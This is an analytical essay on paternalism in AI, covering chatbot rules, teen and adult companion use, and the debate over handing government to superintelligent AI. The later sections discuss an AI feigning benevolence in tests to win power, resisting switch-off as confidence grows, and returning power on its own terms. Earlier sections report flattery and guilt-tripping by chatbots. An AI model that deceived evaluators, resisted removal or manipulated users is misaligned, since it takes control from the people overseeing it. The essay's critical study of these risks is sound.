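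Claude should also care about a user's long-term flourishing, but "without being paternalistic". These aims can conflict, and Askell and Carlsmith leave much of the balancing to Claude's judgement. They are more definite about manner, saying that Claude should not lecture people who haven't asked for moral guidance, add too many warnings, or be condescending about users' ability to handle information and decide for themselves.

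The constitution has a separate test for reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but if he has said he wants to improve, writing all his code for him no longer serves him. The test is sensible, but Claude usually has to guess what the person would endorse, and it may guess wrong.

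| What the user wants | How Claude may resist | What Claude should not do |
|---|---|---|
| To take a legal risk with his own life or money | Say that it is concerned | Treat the decision as its own |
| To vent without hearing about therapy | Suggest help if there are signs of risk | Keep suggesting it when there are none |
| To rely on Claude for emotional support | Show that it cares about his other sources of support | Encourage dependence that isn't in his interest |
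| Overdose information for his work as a nurse | Decline if the setting suggests vulnerable users | Refuse just because it can't verify his job |
| Help with a task that Claude finds objectionable | Decline openly | Secretly do the work badly |

A business that builds a product on Claude can change some of these defaults. For example, it can have Claude play a romantic partner or friend, as long as Claude stays honest, but it cannot have Claude manipulate users against their own interests or withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk.

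Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help. Claude must be open about declining a task but doesn't have to give its reasons. A user may therefore not know whether a refusal protects him or Anthropic.

OpenAI reorganised its rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the company means by them. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Facilitating human agency means leaving people better able to understand their options and make their own decisions. Care includes attending to the circumstances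 of everyone affected. The other two values are harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency.

OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it and help him think it over. But it should not treat its forecast of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. Users can explicitly override many of the Model Spec's defaults, but not its firm safety boundaries.

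Both companies therefore let their models advise a user much more readily than refuse him when the main risk is to himself. Anthropic puts more weight on the user's flourishing, and OpenAI on his intent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. An adult who is happily attached to a chatbot is a hard case, because the same conversation may support his agency today but narrow his life over a year.

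Published rules are also only evidence of what a company intends. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, and in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, Claude sometimes confidently judged users' partners. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance for writing such rules.

### A 14-year-old with a companion chatbot

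A companion chatbot is an AI system designed for adaptive, human-like social interaction. Suppose a 14-year-old boy talks to one for two hours most evenings. Many teenagers use companions, though not all this heavily. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.

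The conversations mainly affect the boy himself. A collective trap is less likely here than on Instagram, because a companion's appeal doesn't depend on whether his classmates use it. A restriction therefore has to be justified mostly by his own good.

Restricting him requires less justification than restricting an adult, since Mill never extended his presumption against interference to children. But a 14-year-old can understand a good deal, including that the character is software, and his preference still counts. A stronger reason than his age to doubt that preference is that the product may be designed to keep him there. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. If the boy stays another hour because the character sounds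 hurt, he has chosen that hour less freely than the first.

Establishing what would be better for him is harder. Most of the companion users in the Common Sense Media survey said they spent more time with real friends than with companions. About four in ten said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion, and about a third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. A companion may help a shy boy rehearse an apology and also give him a reason not to tell his mother that he is being bullied.

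Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). One death can show that severe harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Raine was using a general assistant, so a rule that covered only products sold as companions could miss this danger.

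A one-hour limit leaves the boy most of what he values in the companion, and it will end when he grows up. A complete ban takes more from him, especially if he is isolated or can't talk safely to his family. The evidence supports acting against the gravest risks, but it doesn't show that every conversation is bad for him, so the choice of restriction matters a great deal.

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires operators to publish a protocol for suicidal users that refers them to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The boy in this example stops after two hours, so he would never see the reminder. The word "knows" also gives a careless company a reason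 not to find out how old its customers are.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That provision addressed how the product drew the boy in, but legislators dropped it. Common Sense Media, which believes that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, withdrew its support for the weakened bill. TechNet and other trade groups had opposed the stronger version.

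In September 2026 California added SB 1119, named after Raine. Lecher reports that it sets time limits for minors and requires operators to build in mental health resources and safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the law. Another new law, AB 1709, requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that its definition was broad enough to produce a full ban and cut young people off from essential information.

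All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. Character.AI, a popular companion company, ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025 and introduced age checks. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long they had had an account and when they were active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can verify their age with a selfie.

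Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are under 18. Its age detector correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults as minors. These figures are invented.

1. The detector correctly flags 9 million minors.
2. It also flags 4.5 million adults, so one flag in three is wrong.
3. It misses 1 million minors, who still need a crisis response that works for everybody.

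Adults lose privacy or access for the sake of other people's children, which makes this impure paternalism. A milder restriction makes each error less harmful. An adult who loses romantic role-play until he proves his age has less to complain about than one who loses the whole service.

Australia has tried a much broader restriction. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies can act at scale when they risk large fines. But the total doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have had several accounts, opened new ones, or watched videos without logging in. It also doesn't measure whether children sleep better or feel less lonely.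 The limit is also only indirect evidence about companions, because children who leave TikTok lose contact with friends, which may not happen when they leave a chatbot.

Parents usually have authority over a 14-year-old that a software company lacks, which is a reason to give them parental controls. Telling them about every worrying conversation is harder to justify, because the boy may stop confiding in anything if he expects an alert, and some children are in danger from the parent who would receive it. SB 1119's alert is easiest to justify for a serious and immediate threat, with another trusted adult available when home is unsafe. A legislature should set that rule, because the company has an interest in avoiding lawsuits and the boy has little power to negotiate.

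Checks for control should look at what happens after the alerts and limits begin. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that SB 243 requires operators to tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users. A rising count could mean that the chatbot is finding more children in danger, or that it is sending more children to a helpline for saying they had a bad day. An independent researcher would also need to know whether the referrals helped and how many children moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

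The case for protecting the boy succeeds, but it depends on the means chosen. A ban on manipulative goodbyes and sexual role-play, a modest default time limit and a reliable crisis response would address the main dangers while leaving him a useful tool. Banning all chatbots would require much better evidence that these narrower measures fail. The protections should also loosen as he gets older, since a rule that suits a 10-year-old may be insulting to a 17-year-old.

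### An adult attached to a chatbot

The next example is a 60-year-old widower who has talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, every night for a year. He knows it is software. He sees his daughter on Sundays, and he says the conversations helped him through his grief.

OpenAI changed the service for people like him several times. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying customers protested, and within days it restored GPT-4o for them. On 2 September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

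The man's habit harms nobody else in a way that would justify a restriction. His daughter may wish he called her more often, but he hasn't violated her rights by talking to a machine instead.

It is less clear whether the habit is his own choice. GPT-4o had a record of flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the flattery worse. If flattery helped create his attachment, that is a reason to doubt that the habit is his own choice. But he knows this and still values the conversations. Missing them after a month would prove little, since people also miss their friends. None of this suggests that he can't understand or weigh the facts. His situation would be different if he had stopped sleeping, believed that GPT-4o was sending him secret messages and planned to give away his house on its advice.

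OpenAI estimated the prevalence of these conditions separately in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups may overlap, and the company warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. Still, a policy that treated attachment as a symptom would affect many people who were not in crisis.

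Research on companions and loneliness doesn't show that the man would be better off without his. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos, though these effects were mainly short-term. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT by text or voice for different kinds of conversation. Participants chose how much to use it, and those who used it more were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end. Loneliness may have caused some of that use, however, and the trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

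Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested attachment more directly by randomly varying how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. After a month, they found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, although people could become attached. Together, the trials suggest that a companion can relieve loneliness briefly, but they do not show that the relief lasts. They also provide little evidence about how taking a companion away affects someone who has relied on it for a year.

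Restricting or removing a companion can also harm the person who uses it. When the companion company Replika restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described something like bereavement, and moderators of a user forum posted suicide-prevention resources. If stopping the widower's conversations might deepen his grief, and the benefit is uncertain, the gain does not clearly exceed the loss.

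OpenAI's method made matters worse for some users. ChatGPT switched models message by message. It would name the model if asked, but people noticed the switch mainly from the change in tone. Paying customers complained that they had selected one model and received another, often after harmless emotional remarks, and that the company was treating them like children. This resembles silent redirection. A short notice before the first switched reply would have let users object, start again or go elsewhere.

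Other critics thought OpenAI had protected people too little and too late. Families who sued the company argued that it had released GPT-4o without adequate safeguards, and that the model drew vulnerable people into dependence and delusion. Some wanted chatbots to end conversations about self-harm, not just hand them to a better model. Their argument is strongest for people in acute danger, and doesn't justify treating every grieving adult as a patient. When someone may be in acute danger, missing the crisis can lead to their death, which is far worse than the few minutes of irritation a mistaken switch causes.

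OpenAI's reasons for the two measures probably differed. Routing may have been meant to protect users, since a more careful model may give better answers to someone in distress. It also had an obvious legal use, since the company announced it a week after Raine's parents sued. Saving money is a less likely motive, because reasoning models usually cost more to run. A safeguard adopted under legal pressure can still be a sincere attempt to protect users, and laws often create that pressure deliberately. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, urges operators to comply with SB 243 promptly because users may claim damages. But a company that fears lawsuits has more reason to prevent a visible tragedy than to notice the loneliness of a customer it has cut off.

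The retirement looks more like an ordinary business decision. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired several other models at the same time, including GPT-4.1, which was not known for inspiring the same attachment. It would probably have retired GPT-4o eventually even if nobody had become attached to it. Supporters of the model objected that the percentage included free users, who could not select it, and that 0.1 percent was still hundreds of thousands of people. Companies may stop selling a product, and doing so to simplify their business isn't paternalism. If OpenAI had said it was ending these relationships for the users' own good, it would have needed evidence that the users would benefit.

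OpenAI also had more power over the widower than an ordinary shop has over a customer. He could subscribe to a rival chatbot, but no other company could sell him GPT-4o in ChatGPT with the history he had built up there. This is a reason to give people several months' notice before retiring a model, let them export their conversations, and help anyone in distress find human support, though it doesn't oblige a company to run an old model forever. An outside reviewer could apply the seven tests for control by checking how often routing affected people who were not in danger, whether they could appeal, and whether the company gained when they stayed.

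How far OpenAI may intervene in the widower's case depends on whether the choice is his own. As long as he understands what GPT-4o is and can weigh its effect on his life, OpenAI may warn him, encourage him to see his daughter and openly refuse to play a part it considers harmful. It should not secretly change his companion to cure him of an attachment he accepts. If he shows signs of mania or suicidal intent, the company may switch models at once and direct him to help, provided it tells him what it has done and switches back when the danger has passed.

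## Whether a superintelligent AI should be allowed to overrule people

A superintelligent AI is a system far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. If governments let one overrule everyone, nobody could escape its decisions as easily as the widower, who can subscribe to another chatbot, or the boy, who will outgrow his time limit. In autumn 2026, people who build or write about AI argued publicly over a *handover*, which means deliberately giving AI systems authority over decisions that people or their governments now make. Supporters think people may have good reason to give up this authority voluntarily, but they don't want an AI to seize it.

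### The case for handing over

In October the blogger Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", which treats government as a service that AI may automate like any other. A citizen who wants safe streets and honest courts may not care whether an official or a machine provides them. But a government also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and whom to coerce. Calculating every pension correctly would not give an AI the right to decide who deserves one. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

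Alexander describes five forms of AI rule, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the form called God, people build a godlike AI and establish "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the right goals. They then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", as quoted by Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*. Merely hoping that the AI is benevolent would not meet Alexander's condition for giving it unlimited power. Teslo, a scientist and writer, thinks Alexander prefers this form, but isn't certain that she has understood him.

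An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a moral case instead. It argues that AIs able to reflect on philosophy would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly, and less likely to make horrendous mistakes. Some of those mistakes would harm "digital minds", meaning AI systems that may have interests of their own. An AI that overruled people to protect such minds would be preventing harm to others, so this part of the case doesn't rely on paternalism.

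Teslo considers *AI 2040: Plan A* the most concrete account of a handover. The AI Futures Project's announcement presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the "least bad plan" its creators know. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments also negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, yet the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a "Citizen's Dividend". In this scenario, then, people can become rich without an early handover. The delay would also give them ten more years to test AI systems and debate how much power to give them.

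### The case against

Teslo's essay begins with an engineer at a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. She found this attitude common in San Francisco. She objects partly because such optimists have not explained what democracy would mean after a handover to AI, or how most of humanity would consent to the handover. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

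Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that machines will take over society's direction a "silent consensus". He first made the argument in a Harvard lecture in October, then adapted it for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that he despises this consensus and that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

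Ball's evidence against inevitability is that jobs have survived the arrival of very capable AI better than its believers would have predicted five or ten years ago. This is a fair point about their forecasts, but employment is only indirect evidence about political power, since people could keep their jobs while AI systems wrote the laws. Ball also concedes that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

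In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou, a writer who describes himself as neither a specialist nor an expert, rejects even a benevolent ruler. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. He says nobody can serve all of them at once, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to resist. He therefore thinks no single force deserves authority over everyone, and writes, "I do not consent." His argument is strongest against an arrangement that people can't revise, because citizens who lose out under an elected government can try again at the next election.

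### What Anthropic's chief executive said

In the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over some of its decision-making power to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

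Mills also cited Amodei's public remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said he wanted to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

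Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the Axios report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its story.

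Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety favour a handover. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has disavowed the supposed consensus.

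Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" in November, and Mills quotes him as wanting people "to have the agency over the future". Altman's stated position is close to that of Amodei, who complained that unnamed rivals use such phrases for commercial and political positioning without substantially changing what they build. Both men's companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so their statements don't show how much control people will keep.

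Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for the saver. If her assistant makes the transfer she ordered, it completes a task, but if it refuses because she has chosen badly, it governs her. The distinction is less helpful when an AI takes on many tasks. Suppose a city council asks an AI to schedule the buses, assess benefit claims and draft the budget. The council still votes on the budget, but if no councillor can tell a good draft from a bad one, the vote changes nothing. Whether the AI governs the city then depends on who sets its goals and whether anyone can notice and reverse a bad decision.

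### Four degrees of authority

People on both sides often write as if a handover were a single choice. An AI could have very different powers:

- *Advising*: it forecasts and warns, but people decide.
- *Preventing only catastrophe*: it also stops acts that could kill or permanently subjugate huge numbers of people, such as releasing an engineered virus.
- *Vetoing self-harm*: it also blocks choices that would seriously harm the chooser, such as the saver's transfer.
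- *Directing lives*: it arranges people's work, institutions and surroundings according to its own view of what is good.

Some of Alexander's labels suggest where a form belongs. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from force, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. An AI on that model would do more than prevent catastrophe, but it would rarely be paternalistic, because it would mostly protect people from one another. "Kemalist" recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as guardian of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and several times forced elected governments from power. An AI on that model would let people govern until they threatened the founding rules. A president or a parliament could have almost any powers, depending on the constitution. An AI in the role of God would itself decide how much to override people. It might choose only to advise,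 but people couldn't hold it to that.

The table compares the four degrees of authority on the main problems that critics raise.

| | Verifying benevolence | Obtaining consent | Keeping it reversible | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Easiest, though subtle steering is hard to detect | Each person can accept or ignore it | Easy while people can still judge for themselves | Everything, at least formally |
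| Preventing only catastrophe | Hard, because catastrophes are too rare to give a record | Needs a collective decision, since dangerous people would opt out | Hard, because the AI must be able to overpower people | Almost everything |
| Vetoing self-harm | Hard, because people disagree about what is good for them | Possible person by person | Possible if each person can end the veto | Whatever the AI considers safe enough |
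| Directing lives | Hardest, because the AI also shapes how people judge it | Hardest, especially for later generations | Hardest, because people stop practising government | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

### Verifying benevolence

An AI could behave well in tests because it is benevolent, or because it expects good behaviour to win it power. Suppose people are 90 percent confident that an AI is benevolent, and they give it a test that a benevolent AI always passes and a deceptive one passes 95 percent of the time. If the AI passes, their confidence should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 90.5 percent. If a deceptive AI could pass only 5 percent of the time, their confidence should rise to about 99.4 percent. Passing a test is therefore strong evidence of benevolence only if the test is hard to fake, and a system much cleverer than the people who design its tests could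 fake most of them. Researchers might do better by examining the AI's internal workings, but they would have to understand those workings well enough to recognise a bad motive.

Even an honest AI makes mistakes. If one made a million independent test decisions without a harmful error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95 percent confidence. At 100 million decisions a day, that would be 300 harmful errors a day. People could probably tolerate this from an AI that only gives advice, and perhaps from one that can veto their decisions if they can appeal quickly. But if an AI commanded every army, people might not be able to recover from a single harmful error.

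Zhou argues that perfect alignment is impossible, because no complex intelligence is perfectly aligned even within itself. This would not rule out all authority. People trust surgeons and judges who are far from perfect, because others can correct a surgeon or overturn a verdict. The less people can correct an AI, the closer to perfect it has to be before they can trust it to overrule them.

Benevolence also needs a definition. An AI that wanted everyone to be happy would treat the saver differently from one that wanted everyone to choose for themselves, though both could be sincerely benevolent. Preventing catastrophes requires only goals that nearly everybody shares, such as human survival, but directing people's lives requires an AI to rank health, adventure, faith and family, which people rank differently.

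### Obtaining consent

The saver can accept an assistant's advice, or agree in advance to its veto, without committing her neighbour to anything. A guardian against catastrophe can't depend on each person's consent, because the person most likely to release a virus would refuse, so people would have to decide collectively whether to have one. Suppose 70 percent of 6 billion adults voted for such a guardian. The other 1.8 billion would live under it without having agreed, as the losers of any vote live under laws they opposed. If the handover of power were permanent, they could never reverse it in a later vote, and neither could their children, who had no say in the original decision.

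Raz's account might grant the AI some authority if people could see that obeying it helped them follow their own reasons better, but Estlund would deny that its expertise gave it authority over anyone. Williams thinks handing power to AI is extremely unpopular, so supporters can't assume that people would agree to it. If people later changed their minds, that would be weak evidence if they had spent years listening to an AI that stood to gain power from the change.

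Forethought's essay responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans. It argues that the present course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because there is a real chance that people will deny digital minds any political standing. It also suggests that giving AIs basic political rights is one promising form of handover. This may be a good argument for including digital minds if they have interests, but it doesn't show that humans should lose their say, since countries that extend the vote to excluded people don't usually take it from everyone else.

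### Acting on what humanity would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed another basis for its authority in 2004. He suggested that it act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would work like this:

1. The AI predicts how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge, clearer thinking and further growth.
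2. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people would agree.
3. It acts only on that agreement, and requires more of it before steering the future in a narrower direction.

Yudkowsky illustrated extrapolation with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. An AI that extrapolated his wish would give him box B. This is as easy to accept as stopping Mill's man at the unsafe bridge. But most of the extrapolation Yudkowsky had in mind goes much further, because better thinking and personal growth could change a person's aims as well as his beliefs. In those cases the method combines informed wishes with something like Ben-Moshe's ideal self. It also has the same difficulty as they do, because someone may have no settled preference to extrapolate.

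Zhou, who argued with Yudkowsky at length before writing his essay, denies that anybody has a coherent extrapolated volition. Groups can lack one even when each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people, after all the improvements Yudkowsky imagines, rank three constitutions:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Human rule | Shared rule | AI rule |
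| Ben | Shared rule | AI rule | Human rule |
| Cleo | AI rule | Human rule | Shared rule |

Two of the three prefer human rule to shared rule, two prefer shared rule to AI rule, and two prefer AI rule to human rule. Whichever constitution the AI chose, a majority would prefer a different one. More knowledge can't fix this, because none of them has made a mistake.

Where people's improved wishes conflict, Yudkowsky intended the AI mostly to hold back rather than follow the majority, and he thought it should be easier to block an action than to start one. He described the method as a first step that a wiser humanity could replace, and later considered it too ambitious for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence. These cautions make the proposal much less dictatorial than it may sound. But if the AI holds back, Ana, Ben and Cleo keep whatever constitution they already have, even though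 at least one of them likes it least.

Real people also haven't consented to something just because imaginary versions of them agree on it. If the saver's improved self would keep her money in the bank, the real woman can still ask why she should obey someone who doesn't exist. Extrapolation may be a good way for an AI to decide what to propose, but it is a poor reason to overrule people who reject the proposal.

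### Keeping the arrangement reversible

People could hand over power to a superintelligent AI for a fixed term, like the British seat-belt trial, and then decide whether to renew it. An expiry date works only if the AI obeys it or somebody can enforce it. After their 1980 coup, Turkey's generals returned the government to civilians in 1983, but under a constitution written during their rule that preserved much of their influence. It would be even easier for a superintelligent AI to return power on its own terms.

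An AI could in principle want people to be able to remove it. In the off-switch game, a model of whether an AI would let a person switch it off, the AI defers because it is unsure what the person wants. But this reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and a superintelligence may be very confident. It would therefore need a commitment to letting people remove it that doesn't depend on who knows best.

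The risk grows the longer an AI can overrule people. If each year there were a 1 percent chance that the AI's goals, or the people able to change them, would become harmful, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. A review every five years could limit the damage to a few years if people could still act on what they found, but it would not prevent the change.

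People might also lose the ability to take power back even if the AI were willing to return it. A reader of the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out in a comment that institutions can continue to exist formally but lose the competence to resume control. If people only answer the AI's questions and review its proposals, they stop doing the work from start to finish. After 40 years of approving an AI's budgets, a parliament could still meet and vote, but none of its members would ever have written a budget. One remedy is for people to keep running part of the government themselves, perhaps with worse results, much as pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

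Dividing power is another safeguard. Parekh hopes for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, rather than one or two ruling systems. If the saver's assistant became unreasonable, another could take its place. But many separate AIs would be bad at stopping catastrophes, because one of them might help someone cause one. They would also offer little protection if they were all copies of the same model.

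### What remains for people to decide

Voters together can remove a government, so politicians have to care what each of them thinks. People would lose that power if they handed government to a superintelligent AI, even though one voter among 100 million almost never decides an election. A limited handover would still let each person choose her friends, her religion and what to do with her day, and its defenders can fairly say that bad governments have taken more of those choices from people than a competent guardian would. Pettit would say that a person who keeps those choices only because an all-powerful AI permits them is not free.

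Teslo fears that people would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and she sees no satisfying answer to how they would remain useful to one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up that question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology can do every practical task better than people. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, much of leisure loses its point too. People have less reason to exercise if a pill makes them just as fit, or to spend an afternoon choosing a lamp if an AI knows which one they will like best.

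Bostrom does not conclude that life in such a world would be empty. People could still enjoy things and do some of them for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they accept rules against carrying the ball to the hole. Other people can give them purposes too. If a woman's grandmother wants *her* to sing at the funeral, a machine can't take her place, however well it sings.

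These purposes depend on people making their own choices, though not necessarily on people controlling the government. A golfer can still enjoy her game if an AI prevents pandemics. An AI that vetoed choices that could harm the person making them would interfere more. It would remove the risks that some people value in climbing and sailing, and stop the saver from betting on an invention she loved. An AI that directed people's lives might allow for this by arranging challenges for them to overcome. Some people would be happy with that, but others would feel like an adult who learns that her father secretly paid an employer to give her her first job.

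### A guardian that only keeps options open

Some people who reject an AI ruler might accept an AI guardian that only stops people from permanently eliminating future options. Stopping someone would be paternalistic only if it were done to protect that person's own options rather than other people's.

Suppose a man is about to release a virus, and the guardian stops him to protect other people. This isn't paternalistic towards him, even if the virus would have killed him too. The same applies if the guardian stops a company's engineers from switching on an AI that would rule everyone for ever, because it restricts them for other people's sake.

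Now suppose that every living adult votes, after long and honest debate, to give all power irrevocably to such an AI. If the guardian blocks the handover to protect the voters from their own decision, that is hard paternalism. Mill's refusal to enforce a contract of slavery supports blocking it, since the voters would be using their freedom to give it up. Feinberg would answer that it was theirs to give up. But the guardian could also act to protect children and people not yet born, who never voted, and that would again be preventing harm to others. An irreversible decision about all of humanity nearly always affects such people, so a guardian that protected humanity's options would rarely need a paternalistic reason.

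A guardian AI that protected each individual's options would constantly have to judge which ones matter, because marriage, emigration and even a tattoo all close some of them. It couldn't just count options, since a woman who turns down 50 jobs to become a nun has fewer possible careers but may have the life she wants. The guardian would therefore end up with its own list of what is good for people. A rule that protects only humanity as a whole avoids most of this problem, provided people define in advance what counts as a catastrophe and the guardian can't widen the definition.

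An AI guardian can be unacceptable without being paternalistic. If it were strong enough to stop any government, it could dominate everyone without ever overriding anyone's choices for their own good. People would still have to verify its goals, agree to its powers and keep some way of removing it. The power to prevent only catastrophe is no easier to take back than the power to veto self-harm, but it is much easier to defend, because the stakes are higher and it leaves people nearly all their choices.

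### Whether people can refuse

Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, rejects handing control to AI but thinks nobody has a good alternative once superintelligence exists. Apart from not building it at all, the other proposals he knows of seem to him either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, and speak vaguely of democracy in the hope that someone will find an alternative.

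Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to keep control with the help of AI. Trustworthy AI systems would monitor the others and stay ahead of them, so that no misaligned system became strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but notes that even Barak thinks this requires a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

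Competition is the main reason to think a refusal to let AI overrule people would not last. Suppose two companies want human managers to approve every important decision. If one drops the requirement and acts within minutes instead of days, the other may have to follow or lose customers. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", making a similar observation that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Teslo told an interviewer that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

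If they mean it, they are in a collective trap, like the students who would leave TikTok if everyone else did. A shared limit on how much authority companies and governments give to AI would then not be paternalistic towards them, although it would restrict those who sincerely favour a handover. The delay in *AI 2040* is such a limit, and it depends on both the United States and China keeping to it.

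Mowshowitz's argument shows at most that people may one day have to choose between a handover and something worse. Such an emergency would justify giving AI only the authority needed to deal with it, and only for as long as it lasted. People may also never face a clear choice, because authority can move to AI one task at a time. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, wants governments to get regular reports on how much AI companies have automated their own critical work. Such reports could reveal, in time to stop it, a handover that nobody had voted for.
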